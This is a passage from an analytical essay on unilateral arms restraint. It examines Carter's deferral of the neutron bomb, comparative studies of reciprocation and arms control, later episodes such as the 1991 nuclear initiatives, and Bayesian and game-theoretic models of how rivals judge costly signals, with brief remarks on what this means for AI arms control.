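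Both the CIA and Dutch intelligence accepted that the popular opposition was genuine. Dutch churches joined the opposition, the defence minister Roelof Kruisinga resigned over the weapon in March 1978, and a few days later parliament voted against its production. But the Soviet campaign made any American halt harder to interpret, because Soviet officials could credit their own pressure and learn nothing about Carter's intentions.

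### Neither ally would go first

Carter did not want to build the neutron bomb unless allies would take it, but Schmidt did not want to ask for it until the Americans had decided to build it. Schmidt also wanted the whole alliance to support deployment, at least one other country on the European mainland to accept the weapons, and negotiators to try an arms control deal first. Britain was willing to take them, but it is not on the mainland. Belgium and the Netherlands were the obvious candidates, but the Dutch were clearly not going to agree.

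In November 1977 Carter's senior advisers agreed to seek German consent before production and to link the weapon to arms control. One possibility was to trade it for the SS-20, a new Soviet missile with several warheads that could hit targets throughout Europe. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, said that any such link would be a "political gesture" to counter the Soviet campaign. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said at the same meeting that the weapon was militarily "not that important".

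Some officials doubted that Moscow would be interested in a trade. The American ambassador Stanley Resor expected it to reject exchanging a missile that threatened the whole continent for a short-range battlefield weapon. Britain's defence secretary, Fred Mulley, wondered whether the Soviets would give anything up for a weapon that nobody had yet produced.

The Americans nevertheless presented a detailed plan to NATO in February 1978. The United States would announce production, but would not deploy the weapons if the Soviet Union agreed not to deploy the SS-20. The allies would support the announcement and say they were ready to accept the weapons if talks with the Soviets failed. By mid-March the governments had almost settled the arrangements. NATO's secretary general would state the alliance's support, and reluctant members such as the Netherlands could keep quiet.

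Carter rejected the plan on the weekend of 18 March. He saw no clear evidence that anyone would deploy the weapons once the United States had made them, and he was ready to cancel the programme. Brzezinski warned in a memorandum on 24 March that cancelling would look like giving in to Soviet pressure, and persuaded Carter to defer production instead. When the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, came to Washington on 4 April, Carter asked, "Would you do it alone?" Genscher could only repeat Schmidt's conditions.

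Three days later, Carter (1978) announced in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* that the "ultimate decision" was still to come and would depend on "the degree to which the Soviet Union shows restraint" in conventional and nuclear arms, and in any deployment affecting the security of the United States or Western Europe. He did not mention the SS-20, set a number or give a deadline. He also ordered the Pentagon to go ahead with the new Lance warhead and eight-inch weapon in a form that could later take the enhanced radiation parts.

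By then there had been three different proposals for mutual restraint, including one from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

| Proposal | What the United States would hold back | What the Soviet Union would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, early 1978 | Production of neutron weapons | Production of neutron weapons |
| NATO plan, February 1978, never announced | Deployment of neutron weapons | Deployment of the SS-20 |
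| Carter, April 1978 | Production of neutron weapons, for the time being | Unspecified arms programmes and deployments |

### What Moscow said and did

Brezhnev wrote to Carter about neutron weapons on 5 January 1978. The Soviets at first supplied only their own English version, which contained the phrase "respond in kind". A reader could easily have taken this as a threat to build the same weapon. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* reports that the phrase was not in the Russian text, which American officials obtained later.

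Brezhnev confirmed his offer of "a mutual refusal to produce neutron weapons" in a later message, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, and denied that it was propaganda. The terms were formally equal, but the Soviet Union would have been giving up much less, because NATO wanted the weapon to make up for its shortage of tanks and the Soviet Union had no such shortage. This doesn't prove that the offer was insincere, and many Western critics shared Brezhnev's argument that the weapon would make nuclear war more likely.

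According to NZPA-Reuter's *Moscow*, a news report from the time, the Soviet news agency TASS said that Carter's deferral was not "a significant renunciation" and that he wanted to make Western Europeans readier to accept the bomb later. This was a fairly accurate description. In August Carter wrote to Brzezinski that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapons "if Europeans will commit to accept them".

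Later in April Brezhnev said that the Soviet Union would also hold off producing neutron weapons, provided the United States did. Each side had now promised not to make the weapon, which is reciprocation on a narrow reading, but it is unclear whether the Soviet Union gave anything up. James Schlesinger, Carter's energy secretary, had suggested in November that the Soviets might already have built and deployed such weapons. The promise was worthless if he was right, and it required no sacrifice if they had never wanted the weapon. It would count as comparable restraint only if they had a programme they were inclined to pursue and held it back.

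Soviet conduct on the SS-20 is clearer. In January 1979, Carter told the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany at their meeting on Guadeloupe that the Soviets were rapidly deploying the missile. The deferral had therefore not produced the restraint in nuclear deployments that he had asked for.

### Why Carter deferred

Historians disagree about Carter's motives. Viola argues that Carter stopped believing in the weapon's military value because he feared that using it would lead to all-out nuclear war. Van Dijk emphasises Carter's sense that political support had never materialised and that he would have to take the blame alone. Schlesinger thought Carter decided on moral grounds, though Carter had said publicly that neutron weapons were no more "wicked or immoral" than other nuclear weapons. Brown and the journalist Richard Burt later recalled that Andrew Young, the ambassador to the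 United Nations, had helped turn Carter against the plan.

Carter's note of August 1978 fits poorly with Viola's explanation, because a president who had concluded that the weapon was useless and dangerous would have had little reason to offer to build it for the Europeans. The note fits better with the view that he was lukewarm about the weapon and would not proceed without a firm European commitment. In his diary for the spring of 1978, he also described a search for a way to cancel it without giving "an image of weakness" to allies who did not want it anyway.

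None of these motives was a wish to begin an exchange of restraint with Moscow. The appeal to the Soviet Union came from advisers who had spent months trying to make the weapon politically acceptable and then needed to make its postponement look less like a retreat. Historians often treat the affair as a quarrel within NATO. *The neutron bomb controversy* (Wasserman, 1983), for example, is subtitled "a study in alliance politics".

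Mixed motives make it hard for an observer to predict a state's future behaviour from its restraint, even if the state is sincere. If Moscow saw that West Germany had refused to be the only country to host the weapon, that refusal was enough to explain why Carter did not build it. Moscow had no need to suppose that he wanted better relations, or that he would hold back again when his allies were more willing. Gorbachev's test moratorium was similarly hard to interpret because he hoped it would hamper American missile defence, but he had at least stopped tests that were already under way.

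### What the condition left out

Carter's condition for not producing the weapon could work only if Soviet leaders believed that the United States would go ahead if they did nothing and would hold back if they complied. They had reason to doubt both. European governments had just spent ten months failing to agree to take the weapon, which made the threat to build it less convincing. Carter's statement also did not specify how much Soviet restraint would be enough, so he could accept any concession and then ask for another.

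The vagueness also caused trouble in the West. In October 1978 The Economist's *Neutron bomb wait* complained that everyone had been waiting since April for Carter either to abandon the weapon or to reverse the deferral because the Russians had not responded. If Carter had demanded something specific by a set date, people could at least have agreed on whether the Soviet Union had complied.

The February plan would have been much easier to judge, since the Soviet Union would either have stopped deploying SS-20s or carried on. If Resor was right, Moscow would have clearly refused the condition, but Carter would have learned something about Soviet intentions. The lack of response to his April statement might have meant that the Soviets were unwilling, or that they did not know what he wanted.

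The remaining explanation for the Soviet response is that the neutron bomb mattered little to Moscow. The weapon did not yet exist, its range was short, and Carter's own defence secretary thought it unimportant. But Brezhnev had told Carter in another letter that the Soviet Union attached "most serious importance" to the question, and his government had put much effort into the campaign. Soviet leaders may have badly wanted to stop the weapon and still have valued that far less than the SS-20. They also had some hope of stopping it without conceding anything, because the protests were going well. Leslie Gelb of the State Department had warned the Germans in December 1977 that NATO might give the impression that propaganda was enough to stop it from arming.

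Of the three explanations, the vague condition and the alliance motive are better supported, because the documents show both directly. The third, about what Moscow valued, rests on guesses by Western officials and on Soviet statements intended for Western readers.

### Did it look weak?

Carter's deferral looked weak to many people on his own side. Schmidt had used political capital to persuade his party to accept the compromise, and blamed Carter for abandoning it. Brown concluded that the affair had shaken European confidence in America's willingness to defend Europe. Brzezinski tried for a while to blame the Europeans, whom he called "gutless". Robert Hunter, who worked for Brzezinski, thought the Germans had let Carter down and that Carter had nobly accepted the blame.

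American opinion was less uniform. Former president Gerald Ford called delay a very serious mistake. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978) complained that emotion was overshadowing the military and political issues. But according to *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, 62 members of Congress signed a letter urging Carter to stand firm. Their organiser, Ted Weiss, told the programme that the deferral was "not the greatest decision". Kaplan (1978), in *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons*, doubted the weapon's usefulness and noted that it remained an option.

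These reactions show that allies and domestic critics saw the deferral as weakness, but not that the Soviet Union did or that it acted differently as a result. Viola writes that the deferral emboldened the Soviet Union before it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but makes the claim in a single sentence and cites no source. The SS-20 is no better evidence, because Schmidt was already warning about Soviet missiles in October 1977, six months before the deferral. Showing that Carter's decision made things worse would require a Soviet document that said so, or a change in Soviet plans after the decision.

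A more modest version of the argument has better support. Van Dijk reports that the Soviet Union and Western European communists regarded the weapon's demise as a promising political victory, and that this success encouraged activists to oppose other new NATO weapons. Moscow may well have learned that public pressure on NATO worked. But it would have learned this from the campaign that preceded the deferral, and might not have done so if Carter had quietly deferred the weapon in 1977, before anyone was protesting.

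In 1979 NATO agreed to deploy longer-range American missiles in Europe, so if Moscow expected the alliance to keep giving way, it was wrong. Aaron thought the United States would have felt less need to respond to the SS-20 without the neutron bomb fiasco. The affair also stiffened the administration's resolve, according to an account from ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats. The best-documented effect of appearing weak was therefore on Washington, which set out to reassure its allies with a more powerful weapon.

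### A deferral is not a renunciation

Carter moved back towards production without waiting for a Soviet response. Viola finds that the United States made the components of the neutron warheads between 1978 and 1980 but did not assemble them. In March 1980 Carter told the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss that "we are still building the neutron bomb". Anyone in Moscow who learned of this work would have had good reason to think that the deferral was a pause in final assembly.

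President Reagan approved assembly in August 1981 and ordered the military to keep the weapons in the United States. A directive from that year, partly declassified in 2008, authorises the production and storage of weapons whose name the government has redacted. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists thinks the missing words are "enhanced radiation", and says that two such weapons went into production in August and September 1981. Viola would date the start of production to 1978 because he counts making the parts as production.

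People often remember the deferral as a cancellation. ADST's account has Carter "abruptly cancelling the program", and the historian Lawrence Wittner also calls it a cancellation. Someone relying on either account would probably record that an American president renounced a weapon and got nothing in return. But a renunciation is a promise that others can hold a president to, and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons also led to their destruction. Carter promised only to decide later. A president who intended to build the neutron bomb in three years could have issued the same statement and given up almost nothing.

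Whether the deferral counts as restraint depends on the definition. Maas's definition would exclude it because Carter never meant to withhold the weapon indefinitely. The broader definition allows temporary halts, and the deferral also passes the test of incentive. Carter himself may not have wanted the weapon much, but NATO's commanders did, and nearly all of his advisers favoured going ahead. The restraint was weak, however, and covered less and less once the factories began making parts.

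As restraint in production, Carter's deferral was both ignored and reversed. The Soviet Union kept deploying the SS-20, and Brezhnev's promise about neutron weapons is too doubtful to count as reciprocation. The United States then went ahead with the production it had put off, partly under Carter and completely under Reagan. The deferral should not count as exploited, because there is no sign that the Soviet Union gained militarily from the delay. Restraint in deployment lasted longer, as the United States never stationed neutron weapons in Europe, even after it had built them.

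## Studies that compare many episodes of restraint

The test moratorium, the biological weapons renunciation and the neutron bomb deferral show what can happen when one side holds back, but three cases are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. Researchers have been comparing larger sets of episodes since the 1960s, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that rivals regularly answer a friendly step, while others find that states hardly ever agree to limit their arms. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the studies count different things.

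### Osgood's scheme

Several of the studies test a strategy that the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in the early 1960s and called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. Osgood proposed that either superpower could break the deadlock between them with a long series of small unilateral steps.

The sender publicly announces each step before taking it, describes it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond in some form. Each step is small enough that the sender could still defend itself if the rival took advantage. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. If it doesn't, the sender still keeps taking small steps for a long time. The steps should cover science, trade and culture as well as weapons, and the rival should not be able to predict when or where the next one will come.

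Persistence is the important part because an observer who expects a trick can easily dismiss one gesture, but will find it harder to explain why the sender continues after the trick has failed. Osgood also insisted that the sender had to be sincere, because the rival would soon discover any deception.

Osgood's advice on publicity has held up less well. American officials dismissed Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium as grandstanding, partly because he announced it publicly a day after telling Reagan. Just before his announcement, the White House had rushed out an invitation for the Soviets to visit the Nevada test site, which the Soviet news agency TASS called a distraction. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to talk to the rival in private first. A government that does this can still follow most of Osgood's scheme, but it loses some of the surprise.

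The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made the first well-known test of the theory in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), which covers a single episode. In June 1963 President Kennedy said the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Khrushchev announced he would stop building strategic bombers. The two governments set up a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and by October they were arranging sales of American wheat. Etzioni concluded that the sequence broadly fitted the theory.

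Most of the steps gave up little, as Etzioni recognised. The United States had recently finished a large series of tests, and the Soviet Union may have been about to stop making the bombers anyway. The timing is also a problem for the theory, because Kennedy announced in the same speech that the Soviet Union had already agreed to new talks on a test ban. At least some of its willingness to negotiate therefore came before his halt to testing.

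Etzioni argues that the thaw ended because the Kennedy administration slowed down when the exchange was going too well. Western hopes for further deals were running too high, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election was approaching. The obstacle in this case was the administration's own allies and voters, rather than the cheating by a rival that most critics of unilateral restraint worry about. Carter's allies were also the obstacle over the neutron bomb.

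Etzioni studied a single episode, chosen because there had been a thaw, so his study can't show how often the method works. Rose (1988), in *U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives*, improved on this by comparing six American initiatives, some of which succeeded, meaning that the Soviet Union reciprocated, and some of which failed. The book examines three kinds of influence that might explain the difference: how the two sides bargained; what the Soviet Union stood to gain or lose militarily, politically and economically by responding; and domestic and international conditions, above all those in the Soviet Union.

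Because the sample includes failures, Rose could check whether something present in the successes was missing from the failures. But six cases are very few for this purpose. Even if each of the three kinds of influence could only be favourable or unfavourable, there would be eight possible combinations, so at least two would have no case. In reality, each kind contains many separate factors.

Rose's cases also involve a different sort of restraint from Osgood's. *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (Rose 1992) revisits the lessons of six cases in which one side takes a single step and makes it depend on the other side's response. Osgood wanted many steps that would continue even without a response. If single conditional offers often fail, his supporters can reply that he would have predicted this.

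### Did Gorbachev's persistence pay?

Gorbachev came closer than Kennedy to doing what Osgood recommended. He renewed his test moratorium several times while the Americans went on testing, and he combined it with other proposals, including one to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman put Gorbachev's policy in the context of four decades of relations among Washington, Moscow and Beijing. They used event data, which are records of what governments publicly did and said to one another, with each event scored from very hostile to very cooperative. They tested statistically whether friendlier behaviour by one government tended to bring friendlier behaviour from another. Governments mostly continued their past behaviour, but they also tended to respond to one another in kind. Goldstein and Freeman thought that a sender might need great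 persistence to overcome the habit of hostility, and they described Gorbachev's policy as a "super-version" of GRIT.

This method largely avoids choosing episodes by their outcome because it includes every recorded event, even gestures that nobody answered. But a warm speech can score as cooperation, and a friendlier tone in reply counts as reciprocity even if neither side has given up a weapon. The data also omit secret conduct. In the 1970s they would have included the Soviet Union's signing and ratification of the Biological Weapons Convention, but not the institutes it was building to violate the treaty.

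Goldstein and Freeman concluded that the 1985 moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image with the American public, American allies and a few officials in the Reagan administration. Alan Collins, a scholar of international relations, went further in a 1998 article that Bidgood and Revill quote, arguing that Soviet persistence began to break down Western distrust. In *Reply*, part of a later exchange with a critic, Collins maintained that strategies like Osgood's help states reach the point where they no longer expect to fight each other.

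If that is right, the moratorium failed to persuade its main audience and partly persuaded several others. It is hard to say how much that mattered. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests", which is a reason to keep testing even if the other side is completely trustworthy. Experts from the two sides nevertheless met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and the governments then agreed to start formal negotiations.

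Richard Bitzinger asks in the subtitle of RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* whether arms control succeeded "because of unilateral actions or in spite of them". Gorbachev took unilateral steps in the late 1980s, and major agreements followed. But he was also making concessions in negotiations and changing Soviet foreign policy as a whole, so the order of events doesn't show which of these mattered.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good test because it has a detailed rival explanation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares the failed negotiations of 1980 to 1983 with the successful ones of 1985 to 1987. In the first round, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept these inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology and other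 secrets. In the second round, they proposed permanent access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would check whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing anything else about it. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

On this account, better inspection rules made the treaty possible, and the test moratorium played little part. Gorbachev's gestures may still have helped keep the talks going long enough for someone to design the sensor, but a study that counted the treaty as a response to the moratorium would overstate the moratorium's effect.

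### Why agreed limits are rare

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why rival states build up arms when they would seem better off agreeing not to, a question broader than the INF Treaty. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and if two rivals build up equally, both pay and neither gains. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could remove that fear, and ask why states so often refuse to admit them.

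Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In simplified notation, the first state will keep to a deal if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. $S$ is the total value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward. $G$ is the value of the new weapons compared with getting caught, $k$ is the cost of trying, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheat expects to lose, and the right side is the gain it expects from cheating.

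In an invented example that ignores the discount, secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success and costs 1, and the deal is worth 10. If the weapons are worth 60 to the cheat, the deal holds as long as the watcher would catch at least 44 percent of unfinished attempts in each period. If the weapons are worth 90, the watcher would have to catch at least 78 percent. Better weapons therefore need closer monitoring, and so do weapons that a state can build quickly.

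If satellites and spies can provide that much monitoring, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If they can't, the state has to let in inspectors, who may also learn where the best targets are or how weak its army is. The other state may then prefer to use that information rather than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When the trade-off is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other, and they make no deal.

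They test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. They chose these settings because they cover a wide range of periods, weapons and states. The outcome they study is whether the parties made a deal and, if so, what it limited and how the parties monitored it.

| Attempt to limit arms | Could rivals monitor it without inspectors? | Would inspections have revealed too much? | Result |
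|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No stable deal, then war |
| Large warships between the wars | Yes | Not needed | Naval treaties |
| Armies and air forces between the wars | No | Yes | No deal |
| Nuclear freeze talks, 1964 | No | Yes | No deal |
| First strategic arms talks (SALT I) | Yes, with satellites | Not needed | Deal |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–1983 | No | Yes | No deal |
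| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–1987 | No | No, with the new rules | INF Treaty |

The trade-off can mislead observers, as it did in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes by 1996, though he planned to restart them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspections, most often at his palaces and the offices of his security service. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had placed people on the inspection teams, and the security service that had hidden the weapons also protected him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

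British ministers in the 1930s similarly feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. Khrushchev gave much the same reason for refusing inspectors during the nuclear test talks. An observer who treats a refusal of inspection as a sign of bad faith will therefore sometimes be wrong, apparently even when a great deal depends on being right.

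The Biological Weapons Convention is a difficult case for the theory. Spies and satellites could not reliably detect a Soviet violation, and the treaty had no inspectors, so the model predicts no deal. Both superpowers signed it anyway. Coe and Vaynman could answer that their model counts an agreement as a deal only if nobody arms, and that by this test the superpowers never really had one. That answer is fair, but it means the theory is better at predicting whether states will comply with a treaty than whether they will sign one.

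Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth cover a much longer period in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022). They survey attempts to regulate weapons from early times to the present and judge each by how far states actually held back. Many attempts failed, including the medieval church's ban on crossbows and the rules for submarine warfare before the Second World War. Others largely worked, such as the ban on lasers designed to blind people.

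Scharre and Lamberth explain the results by whether states wanted a limit and whether they could make one work. States are more likely to want a limit if the weapon seems especially cruel or destabilising and isn't very useful in war. A limit is more likely to work if it draws a clear line, others can check compliance and few countries have to agree. They think some military uses of AI could be suitable for control, but that checking software will be hard. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect warships to be much easier to limit than cyber weapons. AI would fall somewhere in between, because a large data centre is easy to find, but an inspector checking what runs inside it might have to see a company's most valuable secrets.

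Domestic politics may also matter, though researchers don't agree on how. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty about what a rival will do. Bidgood and Revill suspect that unfamiliarity hurt Gorbachev in 1985, only a few months after he took office, and that Bush benefited in 1991 from having known Gorbachev for years. Perhaps a new leader gives rivals a reason to negotiate but not to believe what they are told. Vaynman studies formal agreements, which can include monitoring, whereas unilateral gestures usually require some trust.

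### Episodes worth adding

Several other episodes belong in any comparison. Most involved a rival who needed to reciprocate, though some did not, such as South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear weapons.

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, the same year Nixon renounced biological weapons. It kept its chemical stockpile, partly to deter a chemical attack. The Soviet Union kept producing chemical weapons and did not say it had stopped until April 1987. The United States resumed production that December, but in 1990 the two countries agreed to end production and destroy most of their stocks. A study would have recorded this episode as 17 years of unreciprocated restraint in 1986, but as a reversal followed by an agreement in 1990.

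Nixon's decisions on chemical and biological weapons are useful to compare because the same country made both on the same date, facing the same rival. The Soviet Union continued both programmes. The Americans never went back to biological weapons, which they thought they could do without, but they did go back to chemical weapons, which they considered a useful deterrent. The American view of each weapon seems to explain the difference better than Soviet behaviour does.

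The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 are the clearest example of a quick response. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove others from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He said he would do this whether or not Moscow responded. On 5 October Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads, and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, write that Gorbachev reciprocated largely in kind. Yeltsin reaffirmed the promises in January 1992 and added somewhat deeper cuts to air-launched weapons.

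The expected savings made the response easier. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. The savings could have been greater, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to abolish the nuclear bomber force.

People know more about the promises of 1991 than about how far the two sides carried them out. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) pointed out that the initiatives were not formal agreements and had no agreed standards for implementation. They should probably count as reciprocated, but a list should record whether that means matching announcements or confirmed reductions.

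Gorbachev's reply to Bush also included a new one-year halt to nuclear testing. It prompted members of Congress to propose an American halt, which became law in October 1992. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States has kept to it ever since. Gorbachev had made much the same offer in 1985 without success. Between the two offers, the Cold War had ended and both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces.

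In April 2022 the United States promised not to destructively test ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites and left a cloud of debris in orbit. More than three dozen governments have since made the same promise, including every member of the European Union, and 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it. At the United Nations, 155 countries voted for a resolution supporting the pledge. In 2025 Italy suggested considering a legally binding version.

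Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have carried out such tests, have not joined. The pledge therefore looks like a success if judged by the number of countries that followed, but so far a failure if the aim was to get rivals to reciprocate. Governments that join also give up fairly little, since the pledge bans only tests that destroy a satellite and lets them keep the missiles. Zhao suspects that Moscow and Beijing might have objected less if another country had proposed it.

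In February 2019, the day after Washington announced that it would leave the INF Treaty, Russia offered not to deploy missiles of the ranges covered by the treaty in any region until American ones appeared there. Western governments had already accused Russia of breaking the treaty with one such missile, and they largely ignored the offer, even after President Putin added a proposal for mutual inspections in 2020. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he mentions the objection that Russia may not have been able to build many of the missiles, in which case part of the moratorium fails the test of incentive.

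India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and then declared separate moratoriums on testing, which have survived several crises without a treaty. A researcher who looked only for agreements would miss this kind of restraint. Rabia Akhtar, another contributor to the annex, argues that it can be worth having even if it never leads to negotiations, because it gains time.

### What each study counts

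| Study | How cases were chosen | Number of cases | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | A thaw that followed unilateral steps | One | Concessions and reduced tension | Broadly fits Osgood's scheme |
| Rose | American initiatives with different outcomes | Six | Soviet reciprocation | Mixed |
| Goldstein and Freeman | Recorded dealings among three powers | Four decades of events | Friendlier behaviour in return | Reciprocity, but also strong habit |
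| Bitzinger | Gorbachev's unilateral steps | One leader's policy | Arms control agreements | Doubtful that the steps deserve the credit |
| Coe and Vaynman | Settings that differed widely | Three | A deal that limits arms | Rare, because inspection is risky |
| Scharre and Lamberth | Attempts to regulate weapons | Many, over centuries | States hold back in practice | Mixed, depending on the weapon |
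| Bidgood and Revill | American and Soviet initiatives | Three | Response, and later effects | Depends on timing and trust |

The findings that reciprocity is frequent and arms control is rare conflict mostly because these studies measure different things. Superpowers could answer each other's gestures quite often and still sign very few treaties. Goldstein and Freeman would count the exchange of 1991 as cooperation on both sides, and Rose's measure would count it as a success. Coe and Vaynman looked for deals that could survive the temptation to cheat, and the 1991 exchange is at best a doubtful example because it consisted of two parallel promises without agreed monitoring.

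The studies agree more about the conditions for restraint. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is harder to make when cheating would bring a large military gain, and Scharre and Lamberth find that states are less willing to give up weapons they consider useful. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral measures work better once both sides have finished a round of weapons development. An Arms Control Association article on American and Russian unilateral measures came to the related conclusion that these measures could speed up cuts in offensive weapons but probably not settle the dispute over missile defence. These findings are discouraging for AI restraint as long as companies and governments expect the next model to be much more valuable than the last.

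Restraint seems to succeed most often with the weapons that matter least, which also makes it hard to judge sincerity from these cases. Giving up such a weapon reveals little to a rival about a government's intentions. Bidgood and Revill therefore recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, but governments are least likely to take those steps.

Some of the studies choose their cases by outcome, so they can be good history but can't supply a success rate. Etzioni began with a thaw, and the debate about Gorbachev began with agreements that needed explaining. Heinrich, in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*, sets out to find examples in which gradual arms control might have worked, and finds several. In a 1994 interview, *John Tirman (unilateral initiatives)*, Tirman recalls writing a book in 1989 "to demonstrate the utility of unilateral measures". Dodge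 (2026), by contrast, uses a century of cases in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* to illustrate what he regards as the fantasies behind American arms control.

Choosing cases by date carries less risk of selection bias. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) takes three cases from the first decades of the Cold War, before negotiations between the superpowers became routine. One is a little-known understanding from the mid-1960s that kept nuclear weapons out of West German control and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hindsight still partly shaped the choice of period, since CNA also describes it as the one in which the two sides learned to cooperate.

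Rose, like Coe and Vaynman, avoids the worst of the problem by including failures. The two rounds of INF talks are especially helpful because the inspection rules changed while the countries and missiles stayed the same. But researchers who want to compare successes with failures will look for some of each, so the proportions in their samples reflect their own choices. Three of the seven attempts in Coe and Vaynman's settings ended in a deal, but that is no reason to expect deals at that rate. None of these studies started with a full list of unilateral halts and then checked how rivals responded, which would be necessary to find out how often restraint is reciprocated.

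## Models and experiments on how rivals judge restraint

The comparative studies recorded what rivals did after a state held back, but could seldom show what the rivals believed. A government may fail to reciprocate because it doubts that the other state's restraint is sincere, or because it believes the restraint is sincere and sees a chance to take advantage of it. Theorists have worked out what a reasonable observer should conclude from restraint, and experimenters and historians have studied how people judge it in practice.

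### What an observer should conclude

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a sender is sincere. A sincere sender would show restraint with probability 0.8, because domestic opposition or fear might still prevent it. Let $q$ be the probability that an insincere sender would do the same, perhaps to gain time or to look peaceful. After seeing restraint, the observer's belief in sincerity should be

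$$P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{restraint})=\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times q}$$

If $q$ is 0.4, the belief rises only to 0.46, so the observer still thinks the sender is probably insincere. If $q$ is 0.1, it rises to 0.77. The table gives the results for observers who start out more or less suspicious.

| Belief in sincerity beforehand | Afterwards, if $q$ = 0.8 | Afterwards, if $q$ = 0.4 | Afterwards, if $q$ = 0.1 |
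|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Restraint is a *costly signal* if an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating it, which makes $q$ small. A large loss is not enough unless it is larger for an insincere sender than for a sincere one. Restraint that gives up little persuades little, because either kind of sender might try it. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was probably a weak signal for this reason.

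The same arithmetic helps explain why Osgood wanted senders to persist. A step that insincere senders take half as often as sincere ones doubles the odds that the sender is sincere. Three such steps multiply the odds by eight, as much as one step with a $q$ of 0.1. But the odds multiply this way only if each step provides independent evidence. A government that took a first step to deceive, giving up little, has the same reason to take the second, so later steps add less evidence unless they require it to give up more.

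The observer also has to estimate $q$ and may get it wrong. A Soviet official who believed after 1969 that the Americans had hidden their biological programme would have put $q$ close to 0.8 and learned almost nothing from the renunciation, even if it was sincere.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the best-known model of how states that distrust each other can use costly signals. Kydd (2000) found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones, and applied this result to Gorbachev. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the model with simple payoffs that depend on whether a state is benign or hostile.

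| Type of state | Both cooperate | It exploits a cooperative rival | Neither cooperates | The rival exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Being exploited hurts both types of state equally, but only the hostile state would rather exploit a cooperative rival than cooperate with it. Each state knows its own type and has to guess the other's. They play two rounds, and the payoffs in the first are $\alpha$ times those in the second, so a larger $\alpha$ means more is at stake in the first round relative to the second.

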